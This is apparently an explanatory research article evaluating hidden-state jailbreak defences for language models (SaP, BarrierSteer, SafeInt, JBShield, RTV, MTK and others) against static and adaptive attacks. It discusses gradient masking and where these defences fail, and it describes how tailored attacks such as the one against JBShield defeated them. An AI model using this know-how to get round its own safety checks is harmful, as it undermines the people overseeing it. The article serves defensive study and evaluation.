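BarrierSteer replaces the search with a formula. Tran and colleagues build its barriers from GELU, a smooth relative of the function that sets negative numbers to zero, because the correction needs the barrier's gradient at every steered token. The same smoothness gives the correction itself a derivative wherever it is active. For a single flat barrier whose gradient is a direction $v$ of length 1, the derivative with respect to the current state is

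$$J = I - (1 + \alpha)\,vv^\top$$

Along $v$ the slope is $-\alpha$, where a clamp's would be 0. In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the state moved from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$ and the correction took it to $(2.1, 3)$. Had it moved to $(-1.1, 3)$, the result would have been $(2.11, 3)$, because a larger violation draws a slightly larger correction. The signal along $v$ shrinks to a tenth and changes sign. (NeuroArmor's reflection also reverses it: at $\lambda = 1.25$, the slope along its safety direction is $-0.25$.)

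BarrierSteer's corrected state also depends on the previous state, with a slope of 1 along $v$. If the previous state had been $(2.1, 1)$, the result would have been $(2.2, 3)$. The user's input influences both states, so some of the gradient that the correction removes through one state may remain through the other. Real barriers are curved, which adds terms to the gradient for how the barrier's direction changes from place to place.

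BarrierSteer corrects a state only if some barrier is negative, and this on/off switch probably disturbs the gradient more than the correction formula does. If the previous state is $(2, 1)$, for example, $(0.001, 3)$ passes unchanged but $(-0.001, 3)$ becomes $(2.0001, 3)$, so two states that were 0.002 apart end up about 2 apart.

An activation cap's correction grows from zero at the threshold, so the cap has a kink there but no jump. BarrierSteer does have a jump, because it undoes all of the last move towards the unsafe region as soon as the state crosses the boundary. Just inside the boundary, $J$ is the identity and contains no information about this jump. The car's filter brakes early and has no such jump.

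### Token choices and randomness

Even without a defence, a language model's output changes in jumps, because the model chooses discrete tokens. Suppose that, under greedy decoding, the leading token scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.5. Raising the runner-up's score to 1.6 doesn't change which token is chosen; the score has to pass 2.0 first. The gradient of the chosen text is therefore zero almost everywhere, although the probabilities computed before the choice have useful gradients.

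Defences that act on text also introduce discontinuities. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter sets a token's probability to zero if the token fails its test, and Anthropic's classifiers stop an answer once a score passes a threshold. Neither decision has a useful derivative, although the classifier score may have one.

A defence can also act at random, so that the same input gives a different gradient on each run. An attacker can still estimate the average gradient, but doing so takes many runs. Suppose the average slope is 0.1, but single runs give 1.1 or −0.9 equally often. A single run then has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging reduces the typical error in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, from 1 for a single run to 0.1 for 100 runs and 0.01 for 10,000.

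*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes an extreme case from image recognition called Barrage of Random Transforms. It has 25 ways of altering an image, such as adding noise or changing the contrast, and applies a random selection of them in random order. Choosing just five in order gives 6,375,600 possible sequences. Developers also have to train the classifier on altered images, because the changes would otherwise confuse it.

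Mucsányi and colleagues rank this among the best defences as of 2023. But the strongest attacks in the results they show averaged over only 10 or 40 random samples, which is very few for so many sequences. Those results are weak evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker with a much larger budget.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Sometimes a defence's design makes gradient masking, the loss of useful gradients, unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this case "obfuscated gradients". They describe three kinds, which can be matched tentatively with features of runtime defences:

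| Kind | Cause | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Operations with no derivative, numerical instability, or derivatives that mislead over larger distances | SaP's search, BarrierSteer's switch, token choice |
| Stochastic | Randomness while the system runs | Random sampling of tokens |
| Vanishing or exploding | Long chains of repeated computation | A long inner search |

Vanishing and exploding gradients follow from the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000. SaP also has 100 steps, but if each has a slope of 1, as the straight pieces in its penalty suggest, the product stays at 1 and "shattered" is the better description. An exact clamp doesn't fit any category in the table well, because the zero in its gradient is correct.

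Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to protect image classifiers from an attacker who tries to cause a wrong label by changing an image almost imperceptibly. In many of the tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. The attacker had full access to the network and the defence, except for the random values drawn during a test.

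Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. With attacks designed for each kind, Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of them completely and one partially. ("Completely" leaves a little room: two of the six still had accuracies of 5% and 9%.)

One of the six defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had measured an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues' attack covered the full range of random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network's internal state and is therefore one of the closest in the group to a hidden-state constraint.

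A third defence replaced every colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. This makes the input discrete, rather like text. Combined with training on attack examples, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that training on attack examples achieved without the encoding.

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the classifier on attack examples. Their accuracies under attack were only 47% and 15%, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce them below what the developers had claimed.

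### When defenders projected images onto a learned set

Two of the seven defences did to images roughly what SaP does to hidden states. They learned a set of normal-looking images from examples and moved each incoming image towards that set before passing it to the classifier. This was meant to undo an attacker's changes, which were assumed to push images away from the set.

PixelDefend searched for the most probable image within a small distance of the one it received, using a model that estimates how probable an image is. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack. They set aside attacks on the whole system because the gradients through their search vanished and took a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier already trained on attack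 examples gave no extra protection.

Defense-GAN projected images of handwritten digits onto the set of images that a generator network could produce. Athalye and colleagues found that this set itself contained images that the classifier got wrong. Even a perfect projection would leave those images unchanged because they are already in the set, so in principle the defence had an accuracy of 0%.

In practice the attack succeeded only 45% of the time, because Defense-GAN finds its projection by an approximate search, which moved some of these images even though they were already in the set. Its remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the search. SaP also approximates a projection by gradient steps, so a low attack success rate against it could be partly due to search errors rather than the safe region. The published results don't settle whether this is so.

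The parallel with image defences is imperfect, mainly because SaP and BarrierSteer learn their regions from examples labelled safe and unsafe, so harmful states should be rarer inside. The image defences moved inputs towards what looked natural, which is not direct evidence that the classifier will label them correctly. Attackers also have less freedom with text, because they can reach only the hidden states that some sequence of tokens produces.

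Neither difference rules out harmful states inside the region. SaP's polytope is a trained classifier that makes errors, so some unsafe states may lie inside it. These errors are comparable to the mislabelled images in Defense-GAN's case.

### A missing signal is not a missing weakness

An uninformative gradient does not show that no harmful input exists. With a four-digit combination lock, changing one digit of a wrong guess usually leaves the lock shut, so there is no slope to follow and no sign of how close the guess is. A combination that opens the lock still exists, and trying all 10,000 will find it.

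A defence can also withstand an attack even when the attacker's gradient is informative. A score may rise steadily in some direction but level off before reaching the point where an answer becomes harmful.

Small slopes can prove safety, but only if they are small everywhere the attacker can go. Mucsányi and colleagues explain this with certified defences, which prove that no attack within a stated set succeeds. Suppose each of an image's numbers may change by at most $\varepsilon$. If the difference between the wrong label's score and the right one's is $s(x)$, then for any permitted image $x'$

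$$s(x') \le s(x) + \varepsilon \max_{z} \lVert \nabla s(z) \rVert_1$$

where $z$ ranges over all permitted images and $\lVert\,\cdot\,\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute slopes. If the wrong label trails by 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the slopes never add up to more than 15, an attacker can gain at most 1.5, and the right label always wins. A gradient of zero at one image would prove nothing of the kind.

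Mucsányi and colleagues work through a certificate that applies only to two-layer networks, and they consider it theoretically meaningful but not yet practical. It is even harder to apply to language models with runtime defences, because a jailbreak can be any text, not just a slight variation on a given prompt, and the bound fails if the score can jump. BarrierSteer has no such certificate for text, and Tran and colleagues warn against reading near-zero success rates for static attacks as absolute robustness.

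### Is it worth making the search slower?

A defender can reply that real attackers have limited time and money. GCG already takes a lot of computation. If masking multiplied that by ten, some attackers would give up, and a company that monitors its service would have more chances to notice the rest. People who use a model over the internet usually can't compute gradients through its defences.

Mucsányi and colleagues call the contest between new attacks and new defences a dead end, and think most studies assume attackers that are far too strong. They would rather see work on certified defences, on attackers without inside access to the model, and on changes in the data that nobody designed to cause harm.

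Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that a threat model, the statement of what an attacker can know and do, shouldn't set an artificial limit on computing power. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, they don't count one as more robust because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. Random image resizing is an example, because the attack its developers thought impossible proved feasible within months.

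The disagreement is partly about the word "robust", because a defence can be worth having without being robust in this sense. But a defence that is justified by the effort it adds should be judged against the easiest attack that works. Hiding gradients does little against attacks that don't use them, such as genetic algorithms and manual trial and error. Other people can also copy a jailbreak once someone has found it, as with GCG's transferable suffixes, so many attackers may be able to use the result of one search.

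## How do these defences score against fixed and adaptive attacks?

SaP and BarrierSteer stop nearly all of the jailbreaks that their developers prepared in advance. Attacks that adapt to the defended model succeed at rates from under 2% to 100%, depending on the model and who ran the test.

### SaP in its developers' tests

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on Llama 2 7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B with nine attack methods. Eight are static. SaP's polytope was trained on data from running their attack strings, so nobody could have optimised those strings against SaP. Chen and colleagues class six of these methods as gradient-based, including GCG, although one of the six, AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm. The other two are human-written jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. The ninth is an adaptive attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024. SaP was not trained on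 it, and its requests came from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench.

On average over all nine methods, SaP reduced attack success from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama 2, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2. (The nine separate results for Ministral average 3.03%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

These averages combine static and adaptive attacks, which had very different results. SaP reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral, but the rate stayed at 100% on Qwen2. Without the adaptive attack, the averages for the defended models are 0.05% for Llama 2, 1.7% for Ministral and 0.8% for Qwen2. Qwen2's published average of 11.81% therefore combines almost complete protection against static attacks with no protection against the adaptive one.

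SaP's failures on Qwen2 may come from the learned region itself. In one variant of SaP, the model writes "Sorry" as soon as a state falls outside the polytope, instead of trying to correct it. The adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time, which suggests that the states for most of the harmful answers never left the polytope. Qwen2's polytope was also the least accurate of the three, classifying 84% of held-out states correctly, compared with about 91% for the other two.

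SaP's concept encoder and polytope both matter against static attacks. Without the encoder, average attack success on Ministral was 51.5%, about the same as with no defence. With the encoder it was 1.7%, partly because SaP made Ministral write incoherent text under many attacks. When Chen and colleagues steered Llama 2 with an ordinary neural classifier instead of a polytope, GCG succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 30% with no defence and 0.4% with SaP.

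The polytope defence, SaP, loses its advantage against the adaptive attack. The neural classifier reduced attack success to 0% on Llama 2 and 16% on Ministral, close to SaP's 2% and 14%, and neither defence reduced it on Qwen2.

It is odd that a defence barely slowed ready-made GCG strings but stopped an adaptive attack completely, because an attacker who optimises against the defended model can usually do at least as well as one who replays old strings. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues generated the adaptive prompts on the undefended models and then replayed them, since they do not say that they reran the optimisation with SaP on. If so, the 2% and 14% are static results too.

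### BarrierSteer, and a second test of SaP

Tran and colleagues say that they optimised the attack while the steering was active. They used the same published method against BarrierSteer, SaP and five other defences. Their static tests used the eight attack methods from SaP's tests, plus one more, on 80 harmful requests that were not used to train any of the defences.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent, first without the defence and then with it. The static figures are averages over eight attack methods in SaP's original test and nine in the other tests.

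| Defence and test | Model | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaP, original test | Llama 2 7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 60 → 2 |
| | Ministral-8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 100 → 14 |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 100 → 100 |
| SaP, second test | Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 6.9 | 72 → 76 |
| | Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 23.9 | 74 → 70 |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 5.4 | 62 → 63 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 8.0 | 70 → 67 |
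| BarrierSteer | Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 |
| | Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 |
| | Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53.0 |

BarrierSteer let through at most 1.28% of static attacks on any of the four models. It also reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on all four, and by a large amount on three. On Gemma, however, more than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded, although none of the static ones did.

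SaP did far worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 63% to 76% of the time, in each case within 4 points of the rate with no defence.

Results against static attacks were a poor guide to results against adaptive ones. Of the seven defences on Gemma, SaP had the second-lowest attack success rate under static attacks and the highest under adaptive attacks. Directional ablation, which deletes one harm-related direction from every state, had the second-highest static rate (13.6%) and the lowest adaptive rate (32%), well below BarrierSteer's 53%. Its low adaptive rate may be luck, since on Ministral and Llama 2 the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often with directional ablation than without it. On Llama 2, placing a written reminder to behave responsibly around the user's text cut adaptive success to 2%, about as low as BarrierSteer did,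 but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

### Why the two tests of SaP disagree

Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group divided its data. Chen and colleagues divided the attack suffixes between training and test, but not the requests, so the same harmful request could appear in training with one suffix and in the test with another. A polytope trained this way can learn to recognise particular requests, which helps in Chen and colleagues' test but not in Tran and colleagues', where every request is new.

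This could account for much of the gap in the static results, such as 1.7% against 23.9% on Ministral. On Llama 2, the choice of training attacks may also have contributed. SaP's original training data came from three attacks that succeeded about 18% of the time on that model, so it included a fair number of unsafe examples. Tran and colleagues trained on all nine static methods, most of which hardly ever worked on Llama 2, and a classifier with so few unsafe examples may draw a poor boundary.

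The two groups got different results when they ran the adaptive attack on models with no defence. On Qwen2, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in one group's test and 62% in the other's. The rates were 100% and 74% on Ministral, and 60% and 72% on Llama 2. The way the groups divided their data can't explain these differences, because these tests involved no training. The groups must have used different requests, given the attack different amounts of computation or judged the answers differently.

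Chen and colleagues also tuned SaP for each model, while Tran and colleagues used one set of steering weights throughout. The largest difference is on Qwen2, where the weight that pulls states deeper into the polytope was 5,000 in the original test and 0.0001 in Tran and colleagues' test. To check whether stronger steering would help SaP, Tran and colleagues tried five values of a different weight, and attack success stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. But they ran this check only with static attacks and only on Gemma, a model that Chen and colleagues had not used.

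SaP's developers might therefore have got better results with it on the new requests. The second test is still the better evidence of what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because the attack ran with SaP switched on. Its result also matches the original one on Qwen2, where SaP gave no protection.

### The setting behind BarrierSteer's scores

BarrierSteer's scores against adaptive attacks depend on its steering strength, $\alpha$. In the main comparison, $\alpha$ was apparently 0.1 for every model except Qwen2, although Tran and colleagues state that it was 0.01. At 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73.0% of the time on Gemma, 61.3% on Ministral and 18.7% on Llama 2. Averaged over the four models, their success rate was 69.5% with no defence, 44% at the stated setting and 25% in the main comparison.

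Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each model would be reasonable. At 0.1, adaptive attacks on Qwen2 would have succeeded 12.7% of the time, but the model would have refused 60% of harmless test prompts. However, a developer who read the paper and set $\alpha$ to 0.01 on Ministral would get about three times the adaptive success rate shown in the main comparison.

Gemma's 73% at the stated setting is best read as no protection. It is higher than the 70% with no defence, but the difference is too small to show that BarrierSteer helped the attacker. All the adaptive results for undefended models are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each run used 50 requests. With that many requests, chance alone typically moves a rate near 70% by 6 or 7 points.

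The 53% in the main comparison is also uncertain. Its standard deviation over repeated training runs is 23 points, so rates near 30% and 76% were both typical. Two batches of runs on Gemma with the same $\alpha$ and smoothing parameter $\kappa$ averaged 64% and 54%. Tran and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1, and the 53% is the lowest of the seven averages. With results this noisy, that low figure is probably partly due to luck. Static attack success was zero at every value of $\alpha$ except the smallest.

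On the other three models, stronger steering reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the rate was 1.3% on Qwen2, 3.3% on Llama 2 and 6.0% on Ministral, but over-refusal rose steeply on Qwen2 and Ministral.

Luck in training affects static results too. On Ministral, AutoDAN's average success rate against BarrierSteer was 6.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.53 points over five runs. Success rates can't be negative, so these figures are possible only if four of the five trained sets of barriers stopped AutoDAN completely and the fifth let through 32.5% of its attacks. A developer who trains the barriers once could get either result.

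### How strong was the adaptive attack?

The adaptive test took Tran and colleagues 30 to 40 minutes per model and training run, which is less than a minute per request if there were 50 requests. This probably falls short of Nasr and colleagues' stricter standard for an adaptive attack, in both computation and strategy. Tran and colleagues did not test attacks that take account of how the steering responds, which they leave to future work. The attack was also less successful on undefended Ministral and Qwen2 than when Chen and colleagues ran it. The adaptive attack's success rates against BarrierSteer are therefore better read as minimums than as estimates of what a determined attacker would achieve.

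Researchers usually describe Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's method as a random search, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues describe the version they ran. If it was random search, then SaP and BarrierSteer have been tested against gradient-based attacks only by replaying existing attack strings.

The scores are as compatible with gradient masking as with a defence whose gradients would be very useful to an attacker. Strings from gradient-based attacks fail and a gradient-free attack succeeds, but the replayed GCG strings came from the gradients of the undefended model, which the defence could not have masked. To detect masking, a tester would have to run both kinds of attack on the defended model and find that the gradient-based one fails while the gradient-free one succeeds. The gradient-free result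 may be the only one that exists.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the low static scores is that optimised suffixes are fragile. GCG tunes a suffix to one exact computation, and the suffix may stop working when almost anything in that computation changes. The written reminder in Tran and colleagues' tests doesn't correct any hidden states, yet it cut GCG's success from 34% to 8% on Gemma, from 63% to 25% on Ministral, from 48% to 19% on Qwen2 and from 23% to 8% on Llama 2. It did almost nothing against AutoDAN, whose prompts read more like ordinary text, and AutoDAN's success rate rose slightly on three of the four models. If the reminder worked mainly by making the models more careful, it should have helped against AutoDAN too.

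BarrierSteer must do more than disturb finely tuned strings, because it also stopped AutoDAN on Gemma, where 62.5% of those attacks had succeeded without it. However, its training data included AutoDAN and the other eight static methods, so only the requests in the static test were new. The adaptive attack's style was new too, so unfamiliarity, rather than optimisation against the barriers, may explain some of its success.

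### SafeInt and a direct test with GCG

One hidden-state defence has faced GCG while switched on. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, train a small edit to the last token's hidden state at layer 12:

$$\tilde{h} = h + U^\top (W h + b - U h)$$

The rows of $U$ are a few orthogonal directions. The edit replaces the state's components along these directions with $Wh + b$, computed from the state itself. Training chooses $U$, $W$ and $b$ so that, in later layers, the states of jailbreak prompts resemble those of openly harmful requests, which the model has already learned to refuse. Training also penalises changes to the states of harmless and openly harmful requests.

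This approach depends on different jailbreaks having something in common inside the model. To check, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell jailbreak, openly harmful and harmless prompts apart, using only GCG prompts as jailbreak examples. On four models, accuracy on new GCG prompts stayed above 95% from about the tenth layer onwards. With prompts from two other attack methods added to the test, the classifiers still scored above 90% in most layers of three models and in the middle layers of the fourth, Vicuna.

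SafeInt's training also used only GCG jailbreaks, but its protection extended to other methods. On Vicuna-7B, with 50 harmful instructions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it reduced GCG's success rate from 90% to 0% and AutoDAN's from 82% to 2%. The success rate of TAP, which uses a language model to write and refine the prompts, fell from 84% to 8%. Translating the requests into other languages worked 30% of the time without SafeInt and 4% with it.

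Wu and colleagues then used GCG and AutoDAN to optimise prompts against Vicuna with SafeInt in place, starting from 50 instructions from each of two collections. GCG's success rate was 0% on both collections. AutoDAN's was 0% on one and 6% on the other, compared with 2% and 4% when its prompts were static.

SafeInt's edit probably did not cause GCG's failure by spoiling its gradients. The derivative of the edit is

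$$J = I + U^\top (W - U)$$

which is the same for every state. There is no threshold to cross and no inner search, so the gradient through the edit is accurate, provided that the attack software includes the edit in its calculation. The edit can still weaken the gradient, but only along the few directions in $U$, much as activation capping does along one direction.

This makes SafeInt's result more informative than one from a replayed attack, but the test is small. A defence with a true failure rate of 6% would show no failures in 50 attempts about one time in twenty. GCG is also a weak attack on language models, according to Nasr and colleagues, so its zero success rate is little evidence of robustness by itself. AutoDAN did no better overall when it could optimise against SafeInt, which could mean either that SafeInt is robust or that the search was too short. TAP had the highest success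 rate in the static test on the first collection, but Wu and colleagues report no adaptive version of it.

### Activation capping and role-play

To test activation capping, Lu and colleagues used role-play prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. The prompts cover 44 categories of harm. Across the three models in their study, they drew harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a character. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

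On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% relative to the original rate, without reducing performance on the paper's benchmarks. About four in ten of the jailbreaks that worked without the cap therefore still worked with it. If the original rates were in the range above, between 26% and 35% of all prompts still got a harmful answer.

The cap's weaker result is hardly comparable with BarrierSteer's near-zero rates on static attacks, because BarrierSteer trained on thousands of answers to the same kinds of attack it later faced. Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis without using any jailbreaks, so the cap could not have learned to recognise particular attacks. However, they chose the layers and the threshold partly by how well each combination did against these role-play prompts, so the reduction might be somewhat smaller on a fresh set.

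The main experiments on activation capping include no attack adapted to the cap, so the 60% figure measures protection only against existing role-play prompts. It is not known how well capping would withstand GCG, whether the attack replays existing suffixes or optimises new ones against the capped model.

### Attacks through images

Gradient-based attacks work better on pixels than on text, so they are a more serious test for models that read images. Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem, which removes the part of an image's effect that pushes a model away from refusal, on three such models. It cut the success rate of a gradient-based image attack from 76.1% to 11.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 58.2% to 2.6% on ShareGPT4V-7B, and from 31.4% to 7.6% on InternVL-Chat-19B. They counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least two of their three judges classed it as one.

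JRS-Rem worked less well when the text was innocuous and only the image showed what the request was about. On one collection of such prompts, it lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 67.0% to 35.3%. On the matching collection, where the text stated the harmful request openly, it lowered the rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. JRS-Rem is based on the view of Wei and colleagues that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse, and the model may not detect the harm when the text is innocuous.

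In a white-box test, where the attacker could see the model's internals and took JRS-Rem into account, the reported attack success rate stayed low. This is stronger evidence than the results for attacks that ignored the defence.

There is less evidence for CARE, which deletes whole subspaces. Fu and colleagues report that attack success fell from 25–40% to below 10% on two collections of image-and-text jailbreaks, for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They also tested projected gradient descent, a standard gradient-based attack that changes an image in many small steps within a limit on the total change. Its success fell from 50–70% to 5–15%. The headline figures do not show whether the images were optimised with CARE switched on or prepared on the undefended model. If they were prepared on the undefended model, the test was static, and its result is comparable with JRS-Rem's 11.3% but not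 with the result of JRS-Rem's defence-aware test.

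## Where do these defences fail, and what do they cost?

### A permitted state can still lead to harmful text

SaP and BarrierSteer check a model's hidden states rather than the text users read. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a state inside the learned safe region can still lead to harmful text, either because later layers turn it into a harmful word or because the training examples left out that kind of harm.

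Attack success rates count the two causes together, so it is hard to say which is more common. The clearest case of permitted states leading to harm is SaP on Qwen2-1.5B, where most of the harmful answers to the adaptive attack apparently came from states that never left the polytope.

Tran and colleagues tested separate barriers for 14 risk categories and found some evidence that a barrier can reduce kinds of harm missing from its training examples. A barrier trained only on copyright examples reduced the rate of harmful answers across all the categories from 22.8% to 5.7%. The best single barrier, trained on defamation, reduced it to 3.0%, and the worst, trained on toxic language, reduced it to 6.6%.

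However, Tran and colleagues ran this test at $\alpha = 1$, apparently ten times the strength they used for most models in their main comparison. In another test, the same model with different barriers refused 77% of harmless prompts at that strength. A push that strong may disrupt almost any answer, regardless of what the barrier has learned about copyright.

Unfamiliar attacks can cause the same problem as unfamiliar harms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight detectors on four models and ten kinds of jailbreak. Its main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random jailbreak a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. SaP's polytope averaged 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model, which is not much better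 than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to SaP, because Chen and colleagues designed it to learn from jailbreak examples, and Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in detectors that need none.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues propose training a new barrier for each new kind of harm and merging it with the existing ones. Extracting the hidden states took them up to an hour per model, and training the barriers took ten minutes or less. But someone still has to notice the new harm and collect labelled examples of it.

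### Harmful answers from ordinary-looking states

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Bailey and colleagues that a model can give harmful answers while its hidden states look ordinary to leading detectors. More examples may not solve this problem. Checking more numbers per state isn't enough by itself, since some of those detectors examined thousands.

The finding matters for constraints as well as detectors. BarrierSteer and activation capping change a state only if it lies outside the safe region, so they would not correct a harmful state that looks ordinary.

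Two detectors from 2026 instead follow a prompt through several layers and look for an unusual path. Derya and Sunar built one of them after studying the weaknesses of an earlier defence, JBShield.

### From one layer to many

JBShield checks the hidden state of a prompt's last token for two "concepts", each a direction that separates two groups of prompts. The toxic concept separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the jailbreak concept separates jailbreak prompts from the same harmful requests made openly. JBShield measures each concept at the single layer where the two groups' hidden states are least alike.

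For a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless state from the prompt's state $h$ and compares the result with the toxic direction $v_t$. It treats the jailbreak direction $v_j$ in the same way, but subtracts the average harmful state from $h'$, the prompt's state at the other layer:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},\ v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h' - \bar h_{\text{harmful}},\ v_j)$$

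The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both reach their thresholds. An openly harmful prompt should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse.

A second component of JBShield edits the hidden states. If it detects the toxic concept, it adds some of the toxic direction to strengthen the model's representation of the harm. If it detects the jailbreak concept, it subtracts some of the jailbreak direction.

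Derya and Sunar defeated both components of JBShield with an attack tailored to its design, and recalibrating JBShield on different numbers of examples did not stop the attack. They attribute this to the design, because a rule that requires two signals fails if either is missing, and a detector that watches one layer per concept misses whatever happens at other layers. JBShield also needs about 30 examples of each family of jailbreak, and the defender has to know which family is being used.

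#### RTV: fifteen measurements instead of two

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, which they define at each layer as the average hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. RTV measures the cosine between this direction and the hidden state of each of the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B. These 15 cosines are the prompt's fingerprint, $f$.

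RTV then measures how far the fingerprint lies from those of 100 harmless prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_+ = \sqrt{(f - \mu_+)^\top\, \Sigma_+^{-1}\, (f - \mu_+)}$$

$\mu_+$ is the average harmless fingerprint, and the table $\Sigma_+$ records how much each of the 15 numbers varies across harmless prompts and how they vary together. Dividing by this spread gives more weight to deviations in numbers that barely change between harmless prompts. If one number typically varies by 0.01 and another by 0.1, and the two are unrelated, a deviation of 0.05 counts as 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

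RTV computes a second distance, $d_-$, from the fingerprints of 100 openly harmful prompts, and its score is the smaller of the two distances. A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. RTV therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks. Like JBShield, it lets openly harmful prompts through.

Derya and Sunar set the threshold so that RTV would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. At that setting, it caught all 164 prompts they had optimised against JBShield. With a limit of 1% false alarms, it caught 81%.

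RTV also caught every prompt from five of nine standard attack methods, each tested with 50 prompts. But it caught only 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites a request until it works. PAIR's prompts read naturally, and their fingerprints are close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield, which used examples from each attack family, caught 98% of GCG prompts, 97% of AutoDAN prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts.

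When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many optimisation steps as the one against JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, weakening refusal and looking harmless. This explanation is doubtful because it depends on which way the refusal direction points, and the signs they report for harmless and harmful prompts are the opposite of what their definition implies. They also argue, more plausibly, that an attacker who controls the state at one layer has limited control over how later layers process it.

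The 7% result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one type of attack. Most attempts used nearly all the computation they were allowed, so a longer attack might do better. Derya and Sunar also leave open whether RTV would withstand the kind of attack that Bailey and colleagues studied.

#### MTK: comparing neighbours at every layer

The second detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), monitors every layer. Zhang and colleagues built it on the observation that a jailbreak prompt's hidden state tends to resemble those of malicious prompts in some layers and those of harmless prompts in others. These layers differ between models and even between prompts, so choosing one in advance is risky.

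MTK keeps a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's state, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 40 nearest are malicious and the next ten are harmless, the average is 45.5.

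A model with 32 layers produces a list of 32 such averages. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what these lists look like for harmless prompts and flags unusual lists. MTK uses ranks because the distances themselves depend heavily on the model and the layer.

MTK's average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the four models. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks and flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?". A detector that uses a second language model as a judge flagged 55% of these harmless prompts.

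Some of this advantage may come from the choice of data. A quarter of MTK's harmless bank consists of dangerous-sounding prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors OR-Bench prompts too, the detectors raised fewer false alarms, but most also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%. Part of MTK's malicious bank also comes from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues used to build the test jailbreaks.

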